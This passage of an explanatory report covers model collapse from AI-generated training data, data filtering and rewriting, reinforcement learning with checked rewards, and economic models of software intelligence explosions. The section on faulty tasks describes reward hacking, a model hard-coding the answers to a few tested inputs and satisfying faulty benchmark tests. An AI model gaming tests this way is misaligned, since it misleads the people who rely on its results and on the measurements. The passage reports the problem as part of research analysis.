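The experiment probably also exaggerates the danger because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. This removes variety, much like discarding the extreme values in the normal-curve example. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repeated phrases might explain the results, but when they penalized repetition, later models did even worse. This rules out repetition as the explanation, but it doesn't show what would happen if the models wrote with their natural variety.

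Image generators had shown similar problems. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first released in 2023, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied three kinds of training loop. In the first, each model trained only on earlier models' images. In one example, StyleGAN2, a generator trained on photographs of faces, produced faces with a grid-like pattern that grew stronger over several generations. In the second, the researchers kept the original photographs in every training set, which delayed the decline but did not prevent it. In the third, they added new real images each time, which kept the models stable if there were enough of them.

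Alemohammad and colleagues also varied how they sampled images from the models. Image generators often have a setting that makes individual images more realistic but reduces variety. Using it could keep the images looking good while their variety shrank quickly, so someone who checked only a few might miss the problem.

### What happens if developers keep the real data

Developers have no reason to delete their old text when they collect more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of training each new generation of models, either on new synthetic data alone or on that data added to everything already collected. They pretrained language models with 9 million to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Replacing the data made the models worse with each generation, while accumulating it kept performance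 roughly stable. The same pattern appeared in models that generate molecular structures and in models that generate images.

They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If each generation's data replaces the last, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, later batches add noise contributions a quarter as large as the first batch's, then a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on. The total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first batch's contribution, so the error stays bounded however many generations follow.

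The normal-curve example behaves much the same way. The table gives the expected variance, as a share of the original, for three versions of it. In the first, 100 new samples replace the old ones every round. In the second, ten of the 100 samples in each round after the first are new real measurements. In the third, the program adds 100 samples every round and keeps all the earlier data.

| Rounds | Replace everything | Include 10% new real data | Accumulate everything |
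|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 98% |

By round 100 of the accumulating version, only 1% of the samples are real. Yet the curve stays close to the original, because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool and moves the fit less than the one before. A web where AI wrote most of the text would therefore not necessarily cause runaway collapse.

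The web resembles the accumulating version more than the replacing one, since old pages and crawls survive. *Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts the closed loop of the laboratory with public language, where people or institutions select AI output before it persists. This selection may be careful on a university's website, but it hardly exists on a site that publishes thousands of automatically generated articles to attract advertising.

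The evidence for this reassuring result has limits. The language models were about as small as the one that Shumailov and colleagues used. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so even the "real" data lacked the rare facts and odd styles that collapse would remove first. Accumulation also makes each training set larger than the last, and a developer with a fixed budget would eventually have to train on only part of the accumulated data.

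Even when error is bounded, a model can end up worse than it would have been without synthetic data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating model collapse, where later models get worse and then level off, from preventing it, where they stay at least as good as the first. It states that no existing method had prevented collapse in a closed loop with no outside information. A developer who checks synthetic text against something reliable brings in outside information, so this limit doesn't apply to all deliberate use of synthetic data.

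### When 1% is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a much more worrying conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. If synthetic data makes up even 1% of a training set, enlarging the set can eventually stop improving the model. They proved this for a form of regression and supported it with experiments on small language and image models. In part of their analysis, the effect was stronger in larger models. Beyond a certain size it might weaken, but it did not disappear.

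A simple calculation shows how this can be true at the same time as the result on accumulation. Suppose someone wants to estimate an average from n measurements. A share s of them are synthetic, and on average these are wrong by an amount b. If σ is the standard deviation of the measurements, then:

expected squared error = σ²/n + s²b²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If s is 1% and b equals σ, the two terms are equal at 10,000 measurements. With a million measurements, the squared error is about a hundred times what it would be with clean data. Both errors are still tiny, since the contamination moves the estimate by only a hundredth of a standard deviation.

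Three assumptions divide the two papers:

- Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each generation's errors are fresh noise, which partly cancels out. Dohmatob and colleagues allow the synthetic data to be wrong in a consistent direction, so that adding more of it never corrects the mistake.
- One paper adds a fixed amount of synthetic data in each generation, so each batch matters less. The other keeps the synthetic share constant while the whole dataset grows.
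- Gerstgrasser and colleagues are satisfied if the error stops growing. Dohmatob and colleagues expect it to keep falling as the dataset grows, and count a floor as collapse.

In the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, persistent contamination would act like an extra term in the loss that more data could not remove. It would matter only once developers had reduced the other terms to a similar size. An intelligence explosion that relied on ever larger datasets could therefore stall at this floor.

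Whether AI text on the web contains consistent errors is still uncertain. Different companies' models might make different mistakes that partly cancel out, or they might share mistakes because they learned from similar data. Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether collapse requires a model to train on output from its own lineage or can also occur among many different models.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict. Shumailov and colleagues say collapse begins when a model loses rare cases, even if its average performance still looks good. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as a decline in performance as developers train successive models on more and more AI-generated data. Dohmatob and colleagues require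 only that performance stop improving. If a newspaper reports all of these as "AI models collapse", readers can't tell whether performance has stopped improving or fallen disastrously.

Schaeffer and colleagues also judged how closely each study matched what developers do, and concluded that several of the most alarming scenarios were easy to avoid. Some of them also worked on the accumulation result, so their judgment is not independent. But their main criticism is sound, because nobody has explained why a developer would train repeatedly on unfiltered model output while discarding everything else. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that later analyses tie the severity of collapse to strong assumptions.

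Newer experiments are starting to separate causes of model collapse that earlier ones combined. *SIGMA* (2026) trains models on a fixed amount of software documentation, part real and part synthetic. In one setup, every generation starts from the same base model, so errors pass between generations only through the data. In the other, each generation continues training the previous model, so errors also pass through its parameters. A company that pretrains each new model from scratch passes errors on only through the data.

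### "Brain rot" from human writing

Human-written text can also harm a model. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, gave four existing language models further training on junk posts from the social network X. They defined junk in two ways, first as short posts with many likes and replies, and second as sensational or superficial content. Control models trained on the same amount of text from other posts. All the models then received the same training in following instructions.

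The junk-trained models did worse at reasoning and at finding information in long documents. When junk was defined by popularity, raising its share from zero to 100% lowered scores from 74.9 to 57.2 on a set of science questions and from 84.4 to 52.3 on a long-document task. The models often skipped steps in their reasoning. Further training on clean instructions repaired only some of the damage.

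The models got steadily worse as the dose of junk increased, which, together with the control group, is good evidence that the type of text caused the harm. The experiment is weaker evidence about future frontier models, because its largest model had about 8 billion parameters and no serious developer would finish pretraining with only popular social media posts. It also doesn't measure contamination by AI, since the researchers selected posts for popularity and content, regardless of who or what wrote them. If low quality causes the damage, removing AI text would not be enough, and well-written AI text might be less harmful than popular human junk.

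### Signs of collapse in deployed models

No published study has shown model collapse in a deployed frontier model. Leading models have continued to improve while the AI-written share of the web has risen from almost nothing to between a tenth and a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with strong versions of the claim that AI-written text causes model collapse. This is weaker evidence against mild versions, because developers also changed their algorithms, compute and training methods over the same period, and the resulting gains could hide some damage from the data.

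Standard tests might also miss the first symptoms of model collapse because they mostly measure common skills, such as programming and mathematics. In theory, models would lose obscure facts and unusual styles first. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on web text from before 2022 and the other on an equal amount of recent text, and compare them on rare knowledge. The recent text would need to cover the same subjects, or the comparison would mostly measure changes in what people write about.

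Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reported a slight rise in FineWeb's educational scores, which is reassuring but limited evidence about the quality of recent crawls. The scores may have risen only because the automatic grader rates the polished style of AI writing highly, and they did not measure variety.

Developers can also reduce their exposure to AI text without identifying every example. Existing detectors could remove much of it, although *SynthSentry* (2026) criticises earlier studies of collapse for offering no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. At the settings Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text in tests. If those rates held across the web, deleting every flagged page would cut AI's share of English-only pages from 33% to about 12% and lose fewer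 than one in twenty human-written pages. The detectors do much worse in other languages, where Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text, so speakers of those languages may get less protection.

Training after pretraining is probably safer from accidental contamination. Dolezal and colleagues expect it to avoid most of the effect because it relies largely on newly made examples or on feedback from a task environment, such as whether a program passes its tests. AI-written articles on the web need not affect that feedback, though these methods have their own problems.

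Old web crawls give developers a large but aging reserve of text that is almost free of AI writing. A model trained only on this text would lack information about later discoveries, laws and software. Newer text covers them, but it is mixed with AI writing. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) what would sustain models if people stopped creating knowledge independently of them. Filtering can't solve that problem, because it can only select from what people have already written.

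## Making better data: filtering, synthetic text and reinforcement learning

Between 2023 and 2026, developers found several ways to get more out of the text they already had. They trained small models to pick out the most useful web pages, used language models to rewrite pages, and changed the training process so that a model learned more from each page. They also relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own training material by attempting problems. For data not to hold back an intelligence explosion, at least one of these methods would have to keep working as models improve, without requiring more human-written text.

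### Choosing the best pages

Developers first filtered web text with hand-written rules. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how a team built a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, partly by deleting pages with obvious faults, such as very few lines ending in punctuation. Three of these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised average test scores by about 1%. Removing near-duplicates across all the snapshots didn't help. It left only a tenth of one old snapshot, and that tenth was worse than the nine tenths removed, probably because good pages stay online longer than junk and so appear in more snapshots, which makes them more likely to be removed as duplicates.

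A quality classifier learns from examples instead of following rules. To build FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of the dataset, the team had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with school-level knowledge as the standard. They trained a much smaller model to imitate those scores, ran it over the whole dataset, and kept only the pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

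The team then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version. Filtering raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next-best open dataset took 300 billion to reach the same score.

These tests favor models trained on the kind of text that the classifier selected. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse at predicting Reddit posts and ordinary web pages. The filtered dataset also had a larger share of pages on education and history, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

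Another widely used classifier instead gives high scores to pages that resemble helpful answers. *DataComp-LM* (2024) explains that the classifier's developers took questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and paired them with the highest-voted answers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that they added synthetic examples of an assistant following instructions and used random web pages as the bad examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found signs that a classifier trained this way gives news articles lower scores because of their format.

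In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school-style questions than models trained on DataComp-LM's data, but worse on everyday common sense. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM came close to the better dataset on most of the tests. Filters are still improving. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), replacing FineWeb-Edu with text from a newer educational filter raised scores by roughly three to five points on ARC and on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages.

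But strict filtering makes the shortage of text worse. FineWeb-Edu has slightly fewer tokens than the 1.4 trillion used to train Chinchilla in 2022. A compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens, so it would have to repeat FineWeb-Edu more than 30 times. A developer training a very large model must accept lower-scoring pages or find a way to improve them.

### Rewriting the web

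A language model can improve a page of training text by rewriting it. Given an untidy page about bicycle brakes, the model might present the page's facts as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced a version of this method, called WRAP, in 2024. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports that WRAP sped up pretraining about threefold.

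*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of natural and synthetic web text. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the text came straight from Common Crawl. The rest was synthetic, either rewritten web pages or new "textbooks" that a model wrote from topics found on the web.

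| Synthetic text | Used alone, compared with web text | Best share in a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedic prose | No faster | About 30% at every scale tested |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | No faster | About 50% in small runs, nearer 30% in larger ones |
| New textbooks | Notably worse | Often under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

Mixing rewritten text with web text worked much better than using either alone. When a third of the mix was rewritten text, larger training runs reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text only. No single source covered everything in the test material, so each probably filled gaps in the other.

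The size of that gain depends on the comparison. Kang and colleagues compared against unfiltered web text, so a good classifier might have produced part of the improvement by deleting the worst pages. Their results contradict the claim that any synthetic data makes a model worse, but they tested only one generation of synthetic text, so the results don't show what would happen if developers repeated the process for ten generations.

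In one study, more capable models did not always write better training data, which complicates the idea of a self-reinforcing loop. Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrote the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the 3-billion model, but the 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its encyclopedic rewrites were consistently worse. The study tested the text on only one size of student model.

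Commercial developers report that more elaborate rewriting still helps somewhat larger models. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, compares its synthetic text with Nemotron-Synth, the synthetic part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset. By the company's own figures, models trained on its text scored an average of 3.1 points higher across 14 tests at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 points higher at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. The comparison shows that one recipe beat another, but it does not measure how much new human text either could replace.

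Qin and colleagues tried to measure that replacement value. They added a term to the Chinchilla formula for text derived from the original collection:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the original text, D′ is the repeated or paraphrased text, and η is the value of a derived token compared with a new one. As D′ grows, η falls, so the total benefit approaches a ceiling. Putting their fitted values into the formula for that ceiling, at 20 original tokens per parameter, gives these results:

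| Model size | Value of unlimited repetition | Value of unlimited paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 14 times the original text | 35 times |
| 100 million | 8 times | 7 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

If the last row is right, paraphrasing barely helps even a moderately sized model, and Epoch's estimate that repetition multiplies the stock of text by three to five is too high for large models. But the largest model in the experiments had only 600 million parameters. The paraphrases also came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is a poor source of training text for a model with 7 billion. Larger rewriters would probably raise the limit on how much paraphrasing can help, although Kang's results suggest that size alone won't raise it indefinitely.

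Some researchers have tried synthetic data that contains no language, such as strings of nested brackets or patterns produced by simple rules, hoping that a model would learn general structure before training on text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that this helped when it was added to the normal training. When total compute stayed the same, it never worked better than using that compute to train on human text, even if the text had to be repeated.

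### Learning more from each token

A developer with plenty of compute and little text can also change how the model trains. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited compute. With standard settings, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually made the models worse. Using up to 30 times the usual weight decay prevented this, so loss kept falling as the models got larger.

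The researchers did better still by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the standard method would have achieved with 3.75 times as much text. They estimated a limit of 5.17 times as much text by extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models. In a separate test, they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. Eight models trained this way on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three sets of problems, slightly better than 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion.

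A gain of 3.75 times would delay the exhaustion of human text by about 1.6 years, if training compute grows fivefold a year. But it would take far more compute. Each of the five models had 140 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule gives for that much text, so one pass by all five takes 700 times as much compute as a standard run. At the same proportions, a single pass through the 75 trillion different tokens in Epoch's central estimate would take more than 10³⁰ FLOP, over 2,000 times as much as a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could get part of the gain with less compute, for instance by training one small model to imitate the group, which in the experiments kept 83% of the benefit of averaging eight models.

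A follow-up paper, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), combined this approach with rewriting. Adding 32 rewritten versions of each page had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much original text, and more versions would probably have added little. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised this figure to 1.64. Splitting the original page into pieces and inserting explanations of how each part led to the next raised it to 1.80. The model that did the rewriting had 8 billion parameters and had already been trained on far more text than the 300-million-parameter model that learned from its output. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, though the researchers give reasons to think this doesn't explain all of it.

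All these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. The models trained from scratch in the 2025 paper used at most 1.6 billion different tokens, and its prediction that the savings would persist with much larger datasets is an extrapolation.

### One training step on a mathematics problem

Suppose a developer is using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the problem is to count the positive whole numbers that divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. A single training step might go as follows:

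1. The model writes eight solutions, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program reads the final answer of each. Two say 24 and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.
3. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each. The correct solutions now have a value of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. Training changes the model's parameters to make the solutions with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

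Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write the update as:

change in parameters ∝ average of A ∇log π(y|x)

Here x is the problem, y is one attempted solution, π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes it, and A is the value from step 3. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to change the parameters to make that solution more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can find methods that its trainers did not think of. It can also earn a reward for a lucky guess or for bad reasoning that happens to end in 24.

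If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every value in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would fail all eight more than 99% of the time. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known early example in January 2025. It trained a model called R1-Zero in this way without first showing it worked solutions, and reported that the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Li and colleagues also point to systems that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of automatic checking.

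In a 2025 essay on what they called the "era of experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems could learn mainly from their own activity and its results, and so go beyond what people have written down. A stronger system can attempt harder tasks, which give it more advanced experience to learn from. If Silver and Sutton are right, the supply of useful data could grow as AI systems improve.

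Board games provide the clearest precedent. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned only from the rules and from games against itself, and became better than any human player. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this worked because a computer can simulate a game of Go perfectly. Nobody can simulate the whole world, so an AI would have to wait for experiments to learn new biology. This argument is strong for biology, but much AI research happens entirely on computers, where an experiment may take minutes or months depending on the size of the model.

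### Can a model create information?

Some critics think mathematics rules out unlimited self-improvement. In Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, the engineer Eric Holloway cites the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a dataset cannot increase the information it holds about something else. Because AI processes data, he concludes that it needs new data to gain information and so cannot improve itself without limit.

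The theorem itself is sound. Let X be some fact about the world, D the data collected about it, and Z a model trained on nothing but D. Then:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

I(X;D), the mutual information between X and D, measures how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. A blurred photograph shows why the inequality holds. If the blur has made a 3 and an 8 on a number plate look identical, no processing of the photograph can recover which digit was there, so any sharp digit that software draws is a guess.

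The same reasoning applies to a model that trains only on its own unchecked output. The model can't gain information about the world this way and will usually lose some, which is one explanation of model collapse.

Reinforcement learning adds something from outside the loop. If S is the result of an outside check, the limit becomes:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

The last term is the information about X that the check adds to the data. Suppose everything written about a new drug leaves an even chance that it works. That is one bit of uncertainty, and a model could write a million essays about the drug without reducing it. A perfectly reliable trial would supply the whole bit, while a trial that gives the right answer 90% of the time would supply about 0.53 bits. Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can keep improving a model only while some outside signal continues to provide information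 the model lacks.

Proof checkers are a harder case because they don't observe the world, and the truth of a theorem already follows from axioms that the model may have seen. The checker still adds information relative to what the model has worked out. For example, the factors of 8,051 are fixed, but most people would have to do some work to find 83 and 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, and whoever does it learns something useful without observing anything new about the world.

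*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical information theory overlooks what a model can gain from computation, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power who can already work out every consequence of a set of rules. A real model has limited computing power, so calculation can give it structure that it could not otherwise have used. Because the rules of a game are short and fixed, the classical measure implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though it learned to beat every human player.

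The data processing inequality therefore rules out self-improvement through a sealed loop of unchecked text, but not through an AI writing programs and running them, or training small models and measuring the results. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar position from the sceptical side. They say that self-improvement and the singularity are not near unless AI systems build and test explicit models of the world, such as programs, equations or causal theories. They include neural networks that do this, and say developers of recent frontier models have begun to add such methods. Their more useful point is that AI has made ideas easy to produce. Once a model can propose thousands of changes an hour, progress depends on how quickly those changes can be tested.

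### When the checker is wrong

An imperfect check can still help at first. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits. They then retrained it 40 times on its own output, using a separate checker to throw out bad images. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 pictures in the collection. Without the checker, the digits got much worse.

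In their mathematical analysis of a simpler model, such gains eventually stop because the model moves, over many rounds, towards whatever the checker treats as correct. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, but the checker favours answers near 102. A model that starts at 80 will improve for a while, pass 100, and settle at 102. Stricter filtering changes only how quickly it gets there.

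A model that checks its own work has a similar problem. Checking is often easier than solving, so a model may recognize a good answer that it rarely produces. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that this advantage disappeared within a few rounds of self-training, however capable the model was, and that the model's answers became less varied. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether replies met a user's unstated requirements, then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgments. When shown the same replies each round, it accepted fewer every time, until it rejected nearly all of them.

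This matters most for skills that no program can grade. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a history essay is insightful or a research plan is worth a year's work. Developers can use human raters or a fixed model with written criteria, but a system trained against those judgments for long enough will also learn the errors in them. Toby Ord's warning that progress may plateau in such fields also applies to parts of AI research, since choosing which experiment to run is harder to grade than running it.

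### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning teaches. Yue and colleagues started the dispute in 2025 by arguing that it mostly makes a model more likely to use methods it already has. They compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts.

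A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before training. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost always solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

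If reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, then pretraining limits what the model can do, and a shortage of text becomes a serious obstacle again. But success after hundreds of attempts is weak evidence of ability. In a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer about 63% of the time.

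Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 82% of the time. A user would reasonably say that the second model can do something the first cannot, even if both have learned the same methods. This sort of improvement could matter a great deal for AI research, which consists largely of long tasks.

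### How little each attempt teaches

Ord has raised a different concern, that reinforcement learning teaches a model very little for the compute it uses. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. The model may have to write a solution of 10,000 tokens before it receives that one reward. In pretraining, every token provides feedback. Even if each token gave the model only one bit of new information, 10,000 tokens would provide 10,000 bits.

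Bits are an imperfect measure of what a model learns, because most of the bits in ordinary text concern incidental details, such as which of two synonyms the writer chose. Li and colleagues argue that a model can learn more general lessons from a simple judgment of correctness, because all correct solutions get the same grade, whatever their wording. That may explain how a weak signal produced such large gains in mathematics. But the longer the task, the more work the model must do for each judgment. If a week-long task ends in a single pass or fail, the model gets at most one bit from it, unless developers find a way to grade intermediate steps.

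### Faulty tasks

This kind of training depends on the tasks being right. Suppose the answer key wrongly says that 360 has 20 divisors, and one of the eight solutions in the training step described above gives that answer. Training will then make that solution more likely and the two correct ones less likely. Random mistakes like this tend to cancel out over thousands of problems, but consistent ones build up. Li and colleagues argue that a model tends to learn the simplest pattern that earns the reward. If a coding task's tests check only three inputs, the simplest pattern may be to store those three answers instead of writing a working program, a shortcut researchers call reward hacking.

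Faulty tasks also distort measurements of progress. OpenAI's 2026 audits found such tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming problems with automatic tests. If a tenth of the tests in a benchmark reject correct solutions, a perfect programmer should score about 90%. A model that scores 95% has probably seen some of the expected answers during training or learned to satisfy the faulty tests. AI systems can help look for these faults, but something more reliable than the original test has to confirm them.

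## Models of AI improving its own software

Since 2023, economists and forecasters have used equations to model whether AI progress would speed up or fade if AI did all AI research. They usually hold the number of chips constant.

The restriction is useful because chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can install better software as soon as it is ready. If the software loop can accelerate by itself, an explosion could be well under way before the chip industry had time to respond.

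Tom Davidson built an influential early model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023. In his model, better software lets the same chips do more work, including research that improves the software again. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Davidson thought this loop could either die out or keep accelerating. His median forecast was 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with an 80% chance that the gap would be between 0.8 and 12.5 years. That forecast also counted improvements in chip design, so it doesn't apply to a fixed stock of chips.

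### The condition for acceleration

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that a fixed set of chips can do. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers. Let L be the amount of research labour. Many of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how well researchers' efforts add up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above 0, the percentage growth rate falls if the number of researchers stays constant.

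If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A and dividing both sides by A gives:

growth rate of A = kA^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this with a single number, the returns to research:

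r = λ/β

During steady growth, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In a fully automated loop, growth accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Toby Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. His threshold is also 1, but his other values of r are not comparable with the values defined here.

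In the simple case where β is 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1), and each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That ratio is 0.87 when r is 1.2 and 1.15 when r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months, software efficiency grows as follows:

| r | Time to reach 32 times | Time to reach about 1,000 times | Time to reach about 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months | 35 months | 43 months |
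| 1.0 | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 40 months | 121 months | 605 months |

With r at 1.2, all the doublings together, however many there are, take about 46 months (6/(1 − 0.87)).

The exact pace depends on β as well as r. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last and the limit moves to about 55 months.

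A feedback loop that fades can still improve software enormously without meeting the condition for an explosion. If full automation multiplied the research workforce, the first doubling of software efficiency might take one month instead of six. Software would then become 1,000 times more efficient in about 20 months, even with r at 0.8.

### Why no real loop reaches the limit

If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the 40th doubling would take less than a day, and software would by then be about a trillion times more efficient than at the start. But a company must train and deploy a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and growth stays finite unless that time shrinks quickly towards zero. AI could shorten it by making training more efficient, a possibility that Daniel Eth and Davidson explored in 2025, but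 Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

Software also has its own limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

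The value of r still matters despite these limits, because a loop with r at 1.2 could accelerate for years before it reached them. Those years would matter more to the people affected than the fact that growth never became infinite. The equations also leave out gains in the AI researchers' intelligence. Because A measures efficiency, the researchers only become more numerous, so Ord suggests treating such models as something like a lower bound.

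### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research input have both been growing steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. If both triple every year, so that a given level of performance needs a third as much compute each year, r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. Cunningham and colleagues use this value, which is exactly the threshold.

Other researchers have measured very different rates of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these estimates, and combining each with a tripling of research input gives a wide range for r:

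| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, from an older study | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
| All stages of training, from a newer study | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of research input is also uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at frontier companies range from doubling to tripling each year. If all research input only doubled each year, every value of r in the table would be about 1.6 times higher.

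Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating these returns in 2024. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), report that the survey found r may exceed 1, but on imperfect evidence that varied between kinds of software. In 2025 Eth and Davidson asked whether automating AI research would cause a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite both the survey and Eth and Davidson as finding that progress would not accelerate with a constant amount of research labour, so any acceleration has to come from AI adding to that labour. GovAI concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that this conclusion rests on limited data and highly simplified models.

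Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large such an explosion might be. They ran a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, including r and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. They concluded that full automation would probably compress more than three years of AI progress, but probably not more than ten, into less than one year.

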